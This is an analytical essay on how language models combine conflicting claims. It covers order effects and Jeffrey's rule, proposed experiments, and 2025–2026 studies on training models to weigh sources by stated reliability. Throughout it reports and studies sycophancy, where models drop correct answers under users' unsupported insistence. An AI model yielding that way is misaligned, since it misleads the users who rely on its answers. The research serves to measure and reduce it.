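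In Pettigrew and Weisberg's example of a newspaper columnist, multiplying the reader's odds by the columnist's combines credences of 0.4 and 0.8 into 0.73. They prove that, among rules with four plausible properties, only this one guarantees the same result in either order when combined with Jeffrey's rule. The most restrictive property is symmetry, which requires that swapping the two people's opinions doesn't change the result. Symmetry suits only speakers who are as competent as the listener.

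Moving halfway from the current credence to each reported one is also symmetric, but it favours the last speaker. Suppose Ana reports a credence of 0.8 that the 8:15 is late, and Ben a credence of 0.3 that the 8:45 is late. A model that followed this rule would end with a credence of 0.57 that the 8:15 is late if Ana spoke first, and 0.62 if she spoke last.

### Is order dependence a defect in Jeffrey's rule?

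Some philosophers saw the dependence on order as a reason to reject Jeffrey's rule. Marc Lange argued in 2000 that this dependence is harmless, because the same final values in a different order represent different evidence. A listener whose credence in F falls from 0.68 to 0.30 must have learned something stronger than one whose credence falls from 0.50 to 0.30. Since the two listeners received different evidence, they need not agree at the end.

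This is a good defence of Jeffrey's rule, which doesn't specify what the final values should be. It doesn't justify a language model's setting F to 0.3 whenever Ben speaks. Lange's argument concerns sensory experiences, and it is hard to establish that two people, or one person at two times, had the same experience. But anyone can check whether two messages are the same. If Ben's words are the same in both conversations, and he knew nothing of Ana's message in either, their likelihood ratio is the same.

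### When the last word should count for more

Sometimes the order of messages is itself evidence. If a passenger says at 8:00 that the train is on time and at 8:10 that it is late, the passenger is describing two different moments, and a model asked about the train at 8:11 should rely on the later report.

When a user changes their mind, the second opinion also deserves more weight than the first. Suppose that 70 percent of users are right initially. After a second look, half of those who were wrong correct themselves, and a tenth of those who were right switch to the wrong answer. If A is right, a user will say B and then A with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If B is right, the probability of the same sequence is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. The sequence therefore favours A by a ratio of 2.1, and a model that started with a credence of 0.80 in A should end at 0.90. If the user says A and then B, the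 model should end at 0.65.

Other messages make sense only after the claim they rebut. For example, "I was looking at last year's timetable" cancels an earlier claim by the same user. Weisberg thought Jeffrey's rule could not handle this kind of later doubt.

The order in which people are consulted can also change what they say. Pettigrew and Weisberg imagine interviewing two pundits, one of whom gives a serious opinion if consulted first but is so insulted at coming second that he adopts wild views. Similarly, a colleague might read the first opinion before giving the second. They may then agree only to go along, or disagree because they have spotted an error.

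In all these cases, conditioning on the whole transcript gives the right answer, because the transcript records who spoke when. An order effect is a fault only if the order tells the listener nothing. An experimenter can make the order uninformative by stating in the prompt that two people answered separately at the same time and that a coin toss decided whose message came first.

### Testing whether a model follows the last speaker

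Suppose a model has a credence of 0.80 in A, and two of the user's colleagues are each right 70 percent of the time. One says A and the other says B. A model that multiplies odds will end at 0.80 in either order, because the two likelihood ratios cancel. A model that resets its credence in the latest claim to the speaker's reliability will end with a credence in A of 0.70 if A comes last and 0.30 if B comes last.

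Many models may fall between the two. A simple way to describe them is

new log-odds of A = w × old log-odds of A + s

Here s is the strength of the new message, positive if it supports A and negative if it supports B, and w is the weight the model gives to what it thought before. The weight is 1 for Bayes' rule and 0 for a model that resets. After one message for A and one of equal strength for B, the log-odds in the two orders differ by 2 × (1 − w) × s, taking s as positive. When Kawada and Kellis compared nine models' responses to proposed answers in arithmetic, they found weights from 0.20 to 0.65. If models gave the same weight to what earlier speakers had said, the order of two colleagues would matter a good deal:

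| Weight on earlier log-odds (w) | Credence in A if the model hears A last | Credence in A if the model hears B last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

With a weight of 0.20, the last speaker decides the model's answer. By the same reasoning, the order of claims would barely matter for the small models in the hint-following study, whose corresponding weights were between 0.92 and 1.09. But in both experiments the starting credences came from the models' own knowledge of different questions, so neither tested whether a model retains what an earlier speaker has told it.

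To find out, a researcher could choose questions on which the model is initially undecided, present the two colleagues' messages in both orders, and measure the model's credence before the first message and after each one. The shift after the first message gives s, and the gap between the two final credences then gives w. Swapping which colleague endorses which answer would remove any effect of names or of the answers themselves.

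The researcher should run the experiment once with both messages in a single turn and once with a reply from the model between them. Models often keep an earlier answer when it is visible to them, as Gemma 3 did in the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues. A model that answers A after the first colleague's message may therefore keep that answer when the second colleague disagrees, which would favour the first speaker and could hide a tendency to follow the last one. The single-turn version avoids this problem because it contains no earlier reply from the model.

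A second version could use Ana and Ben's trains, with the starting credences and the strength of each message stated in the prompt. A model that multiplies odds should give 0.71 and 0.48 in both orders. A model that resets should give 0.63 and 0.30 when Ana speaks first, and 0.80 and 0.52 when Ben does. This version would also reveal a model that treats the two claims as unrelated, because such a model would answer 0.80 and 0.30 in both orders. Comparing the two orders alone would not reveal this mistake.

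### Order effects in language models

Three studies from 2026 tested whether models respond to the order of evidence, though the evidence was data or a user's choices between flights, not conflicting claims by different people. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models a biological hypothesis and a list of experimental results, and asked for the probability that the hypothesis was true. In one test, they used nine neutral results and one that strongly supported the hypothesis. They placed the supporting result first, fourth, seventh or tenth, and kept the others in the same order. A model that responded only to the content of the results would give the same probability each time.

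The researchers measured the difference in decibans, a logarithmic unit in which an increase of 1 multiplies the odds by 1.26. The last column of the table converts this difference to a credence, assuming the model's credence would have been 0.50 with the supporting item placed later. The Ibis0 models are versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B that they trained to make accurate probability forecasts.

| Model | Credence with the item first, compared with later positions (decibans) | Where 0.50 would move |
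|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, classifier version | +1.01 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3, answering directly | +0.69 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3, reasoning first | +0.20 | 0.51 |
| Ibis0, answering directly | +0.18 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | 0.48 |
| Ibis0, reasoning first | −0.27 | 0.48 |

All the order effects except GPT-5.6 Sol's are statistically distinguishable from zero, but they are small. An endorsement from someone who is right 70 percent of the time should count for 3.7 decibans on a two-answer question, more than three times the largest effect in the table. Written reasoning moved both Qwen3 and Ibis0 about half a deciban towards favouring later items, though the evidence is weaker for Qwen3. The classifier had the largest order effect even though its forecasts were the most accurate.

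These averages could hide larger effects in opposite directions on different hypotheses. Comparing the first position with the rest also misses some patterns. For example, when Ibis0 answered directly, it gave the supporting item as much extra weight in last place as in first.

The test also can't show whether models follow the last speaker, because only one of the ten items had any force. Another of Igoe and colleagues' tests came closer. It paired a supporting result with an equally strong opposing one and compared the effect of the pair with the sum of the two separate effects. The discrepancy was 0.26 decibans for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1.55 for Claude Opus 5 and 7.54 for Qwen3 answering directly. However, they presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results to remove any effect of order. A model that always followed the later of two equally strong results would therefore have a discrepancy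 of zero, the same as a perfect Bayesian.

Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, found clearer signs of order dependence. They gave GPT, Llama and Qwen models, including GPT-4o, a few points on an unknown curve one at a time and asked them to predict other points without writing out their reasoning. They presented the same points with the most informative first, with the least informative first, or in random order. The models' confidence fell and then recovered, reaching its low point early when the most informative points came first and late when they came last. Lei and Cooper ran the same sequences through a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for estimating curves. Its final state depended only on which points it was given, whereas the models' final predictions could also depend on the order.

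Any learner's confidence will take a different path when the informative data come sooner, so the timing of the low point is not a fault. The differences at the end are harder to defend, though part of the difference in confidence may come from how Lei and Cooper measured it. They used token probabilities, and a different order changes the text before the answer.

Lei and Cooper also inserted a point that contradicted the rest, either midway or late in the sequence. Accuracy dropped abruptly, and the models recovered least when the contradiction came late. Lei and Cooper attribute this to fewer supporting points following it. A Bayesian learner would also count the points before the contradiction, so their explanation implies that the models gave recent points more weight. A user's objection at the end of a long exchange could also get extra weight, but these experiments used curves, which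 are very different from conversation.

Other evidence also conflicts. Igoe and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models gave old observations less weight than an ideal observer would, and others in which models favoured whatever came first or stayed close to an initial number.

Fine-tuned models have done better on evidence about a user's preferences. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied two versions of Gemma-2 9B that recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model chooses one of three flights for a user and then learns which one the user preferred. One version was trained to imitate the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, and the other was trained on the users' actual choices. On the original test conversations, the first agreed with the ideal assistant 84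 percent of the time and the second 69 percent. Shuffling the first four rounds did not significantly change either figure. The researchers also estimated the models' beliefs about the user from their internal activations, and these estimates were also insensitive to order.

Both versions passed, so the Bayesian training signal can't be the reason they did. The original Gemma can't serve as a comparison, because its recommendations were near chance in any order. The average could also stay the same while individual recommendations changed in both directions, so a stricter test would count how often reshuffling a conversation changes the recommended flight.

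The flight task is also an easy test of order effects. Each user had fixed preferences and, in the original and shuffled conversations, always chose the flight that suited them best, so no round contradicted another and the model never had to decide whom to believe. A model could learn to treat these rounds as interchangeable and still side with whichever colleague wrote last when two disagree.

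## Can models be trained to weigh claims by reliability?

A model can learn whom to believe only from examples in which the right response depends on how reliable the speaker is. Yang and Yeung (2026) argue in *Resist, Update, Reject* that most training against sycophancy contains no such examples. Such training can make a model more or less deferential overall, but can't teach it to distinguish a good source from a useless one.

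### Labels that ignore the source

The training they criticise uses two kinds of message. In one, a user merely insists that the answer is wrong, and the preferred reply keeps the answer. In the other, a source testifies to a different answer, and the preferred reply adopts it. These labels fit both a model that follows only reliable sources and a model that follows every source. Changing which sources are reliable, while keeping the prompts and preferred replies the same, would not change any model's training loss. The loss therefore does not favour either policy, and in statistical terms the data do not identify the effect of reliability.

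A developer can still adjust the balance between the two kinds of example:

training loss = loss on insistence + w × loss on testimony

Yang and Yeung trained Qwen2.5-7B at six values of w. They then tested it with two sources whose sentences differed only in the reliability they stated. The uninformative source was right half the time on two-answer questions, so the model should have ignored it.

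| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Keeps its answer when a user insists | Accepts the reliable source | Rejects the uninformative source |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| w = 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| w = 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| w = 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| w = 1 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| w = 2 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Untrained | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Untrained, with the rule in the prompt | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.57 |

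If a model treated the two sources alike, the last two columns would add up to 1. The untrained model's total is 1.19, so it could partly tell the sources apart. The trained versions' totals range from 0.84 to 1.08, so training removed most or all of that ability, though some of these totals are lower because unreadable replies counted as failures.

The argument about labels explains why training didn't improve this ability, but not why training destroyed it in one small model, averaged over two training runs. Both policies have the same loss, so a model could have kept whatever ability it started with. The hint-following reward that Guo and colleagues studied has a similar weakness because it doesn't depend on who gave the hint.

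### Making the right answer depend on r

Yang and Yeung's remedy is a benchmark in which the label depends on the source's accuracy. Each question has two answers and several independent cues, each with its own reliability. Adding the cues' log-odds, or equivalently multiplying their odds, gives the prior. Suppose cues with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 favour A and a cue with a reliability of 0.7 favours B. The odds of A are 4 × 1.5 × 3/7 = 2.57, so the prior probability of A is 0.72.

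A source then asserts the opposite answer, B, and states the probability r that its reports are correct. The model should switch to B only if r exceeds the prior. In the example, it should switch if r = 0.75 and keep its answer if r = 0.70. The priors range from about 0.6 to 0.9, so the same r can justify switching on some questions but not on others.

They trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses a preferred and a rejected reply to each prompt. Let d be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred reply, minus the corresponding amount for the rejected one. DPO minimises

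−log(1/(1 + e^(−βd)))

where β is a constant. This loss falls as the gap between the two replies widens. Yang and Yeung added a smaller term that rewards the preferred reply's probability directly. For comparison, they also trained a version by supervised fine-tuning, or imitation, which raises the probability of the preferred reply and never shows the model a rejected one.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Share of correct decisions |
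|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.64 |
| Untrained, with the rule in the prompt | 0.72 |
| Untrained, with worked examples in the prompt | 0.46 |
| DPO, average of three runs | 0.84 |
| DPO, with "switch" and "keep" examples on different questions | 0.80 |
| IPO, another preference method | 0.86 |
| Imitation of the preferred replies | 0.50 |

The DPO version scored 0.86 on new questions. With the same kind of training, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.60 to an average of 0.87 across three runs, though one run reached only 0.74.

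An accuracy of 0.84 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model could score almost as well while ignoring the prior. On an even mix of the six stated accuracies used in training (0.50, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95) and priors of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, a model that switched whenever the stated accuracy was at least 0.8 would be right 83 percent of the time. A model that never switched would be right 58 percent of the time, which is better than the imitation-trained model did on the benchmark.

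The thresholds are better evidence that the model uses the prior. In all three DPO runs, the stated accuracy at which Qwen switched half the time rose with the prior. On average, it rose from 0.75 for the lowest priors to 0.89 for the highest, only half as far as the correct rise from about 0.60 to 0.90. In log-odds, the trained model gave its prior a weight of about 0.55, where Bayes' rule requires 1. That is within the range Kawada and Kellis found in models without this training.

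### Whose figure the model believes

Yang and Yeung estimate that the bias towards keeping answers averages about 0.1. The thresholds suggest that most of it occurs when the prior is weak. If the cues give A a probability of 0.60 and a source with r = 0.70 says B, the model should switch, but it will usually keep A.

The model's performance also depends on how the prompt states a source's reliability. After training on decimals, the model made 81 percent of decisions correctly when the prompt gave percentages, but only 43 percent when it described a source as "correct on about 3 of 4 comparable cases". On stated accuracies absent from training, such as 0.65 and 0.75, the model scored 0.66. Yang and Yeung count this as generalization, but never switching would score 0.63 on an even mix of those values.

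The trained model learned to look past prestige. When a senior expert's stated accuracy was 50 percent, it kept its answer 85 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent before training. The most serious limit is that it often failed to favor an audited accuracy figure over the source's own claim. In another test, an independent audit gave the source's true accuracy, and the source then claimed a different one. The trained model acted on the audit in only 25 percent of cases, down from 46 percent before training. Moving the audit closer to the decision raised this to 56 percent, but the model's choices then hardly varied with r.

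Users who describe their own expertise are in the position of that source. Suppose a user says, "I'm right about these things 95 percent of the time." Some people who say this exaggerate, so r, the probability that the user is right, might be only 0.75. A model that gives its own answer a probability of 0.80 should then keep it. A model that takes the stated figure as r will switch to the user's answer, even if the conversation records the user's past mistakes.

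Training of this kind could even create a weakness that many models don't have now, because a model that acts on self-reported accuracy gives users a reason to exaggerate. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Seo and colleagues, users who claimed expertise had hardly more influence than those who didn't. Yang and Yeung suggest adding training examples in which the audit and the claim conflict. The provenance training by Huang, Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by putting each source's past record in the prompt, but an assistant rarely has such a record for a user.

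### Learning from a Bayesian assistant

Imitation worked much better in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025), which used a flight-recommendation task to teach models to update on evidence. The paper's ideal assistant starts with equal credence in 624 possible sets of user preferences. Each time the user chooses a flight, the assistant drops the sets under which another flight would have been better and scales up its credence in the rest.

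Three models learned from this assistant's recommendations, including its early mistakes. Other copies of the models learned from the recommendations of an oracle, which always matched the user's choice. The table gives the accuracy after five rounds of Gemma 2 9B, which was trained only on flights. Guessing would score 33 percent.

| Training | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
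| None | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| Oracle's recommendations | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| Bayesian assistant's recommendations | 76% | 66% | 73% |

Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same ordering on all three tasks. The assistant itself scored 81 percent on flights, and its mistakes were useful because they were reasonable guesses from the evidence it had so far. By contrast, when Qiu and colleagues replaced 40 percent of the oracle's recommendations with random wrong ones, Gemma reached only 45 percent.

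Developers face the same choice when training a model on testimony. They could reward a switch whenever the source turned out to be right, or whenever r exceeded the prior. The flight results suggest that a model would learn more from the same number of examples with the second, Bayesian label.

Tsvilodub and colleagues decoded Gemma's beliefs about the user from its activations. These beliefs were closer to the assistant's in the Bayes-trained version than in the oracle-trained one. To test whether the models used these beliefs, the researchers blended in the average activations from conversations with a particular kind of user, such as one who strongly preferred cheap flights. They scored each model on whether its recommendation changed when the assistant's would have and stayed the same otherwise. The Bayes-trained version scored 0.77 and the oracle-trained version 0.52.

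They also fed the decoded beliefs into the assistant's formula for choosing a flight. This raised agreement with the assistant by 9 percentage points for the oracle-trained version but only 2 for the Bayes-trained version, so the Bayes-trained version was already making nearly full use of its beliefs. Training a model to imitate a Bayesian can therefore improve both its beliefs and how it acts on them, at least in a small, highly structured task.

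Training Gemma to imitate a Bayesian assistant did not teach it to judge reliability. Users are the authority on their own tastes, and the assistant treats every choice they make as infallible. When simulated users chose the wrong flight 10 to 60 percent of the time, the trained Gemma was more accurate than the assistant. A single careless choice can make the assistant permanently rule out a user's real preferences, and Gemma had copied its method only approximately. Gemma's tolerance for error is useful, but it did not learn this from careless users, because its training included none.

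### Why did imitation fail on the benchmark?

Yang and Yeung conclude that preference optimization is necessary, but the flight results show that it isn't necessary for learning a Bayesian rule in general. Qiu and colleagues trained Gemma with both imitation and DPO, a form of preference optimization, and call the results comparable. Imitation reached 76 percent accuracy and DPO 66 percent, whereas DPO did better on Yang and Yeung's benchmark. Yang and Yeung updated only a small set of added weights, but that can't explain why imitation failed in their study, because doing the same on the flight task lowered imitation's accuracy only to 70 percent. Atwell and colleagues also made a model more Bayesian by imitation.

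Missing information is also an unlikely cause. If there are only two actions, making "keep" more probable makes "switch" less probable, so the preferred replies alone are enough to determine which action is right on every question. The failure must therefore lie in how the model learned from them.

The training settings are a plausible cause. Yang and Yeung chose them while developing the preference-trained version, then kept them fixed for imitation. This makes the comparison fair in one sense, but imitation might have needed a different learning rate or more steps. The format of the replies may also matter. In the flight task, the reply is a stock sentence in which only the flight number varies, and each conversation contains five such decisions. On the benchmark, the model writes a structured report. Part of the imitation loss comes from wording that is the same whichever action is right,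 whereas in DPO any identical opening text cancels out of d.

Both explanations are guesses. Training on the benchmark with one-word replies, at several learning rates, could test them. Until someone does that, the failure has been shown for only one training recipe on one model.

### Does reducing sycophancy have to reduce useful updating?

Shapira and colleagues found that when prompts warned models about users, the models deferred less to users but also updated less on credible sources. This is partly why people worry that a less sycophantic model will also ignore good corrections. The problem with labels may be one reason for the result, since a warning that leaves out reliability gives a model little help in deciding which claims to resist.

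Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested the worry by training four small open models. They measured how often a model dropped a right answer when the user suggested a wrong one without evidence (yielding), and how often it corrected a wrong answer after reading a note that supported the right one (updating). They trained one version of each model only to resist pressure, and another to resist pressure and accept evidence. The table shows the percentage-point changes for Llama 3.1 8B.

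| Questions | Resistance training: yielding | Resistance training: updating | Joint training: yielding | Joint training: updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Little-known facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| True or false claims | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Algebra problems | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

Resistance training severely damaged performance on true-or-false claims, and joint training repaired the damage while keeping most of the benefit. On algebra, joint training made the model yield more. Ma and colleagues count a trade-off in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set after joint training, but they include small declines, so serious ones were less common than the count suggests. The earlier *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) also found that training a model only to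 resist made it reject right answers, and that balanced training did best overall.

The worry is therefore justified for training that teaches only resistance, but the loss can be avoided. The joint training results still don't show that a model can weigh sources. The notes always supported the right answer, so a model could do well by accepting any text that looked like a reference note. It might accept a false note just as readily, but Ma and colleagues did not test this.

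Yang and Yeung's benchmark includes an unreliable source, and their results are the best evidence that training can make a model better at both accepting reliable sources and rejecting unreliable ones. On the kinds of source description used in training, Qwen2.5-7B learned to accept all reliable sources, up from 67 percent, and to reject all uninformative ones, up from 52 percent. It also kept its answer against insistence without evidence 74 percent of the time, up from 16 percent. But these sources stated their reliability, and the questions came with cues that fixed the prior. In an ordinary conversation, the model would have to estimate both, and nobody has shown that the trained rule still works with those estimates.

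Training may not be the only way to separate the two behaviours. In a companion paper, *Resist and Update* (2026), Yang and Yeung had the model answer a second version of the prompt with the pressure removed. They then held the internal components that carry its answer and confidence close to their values in that version. This made the model resist pressure while still responding to evidence. The method requires two passes through the model, and a single-pass version was less effective.

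The size of the trade-off also depends on how much a model is allowed to write before it answers. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) measured both how models abandoned right answers and how they corrected wrong ones, and found that even an uninformative objection can help a model correct itself if it has room to reason. A limit on reply length could therefore make a model look more sycophantic, or training look more harmful, than it would be in normal use.
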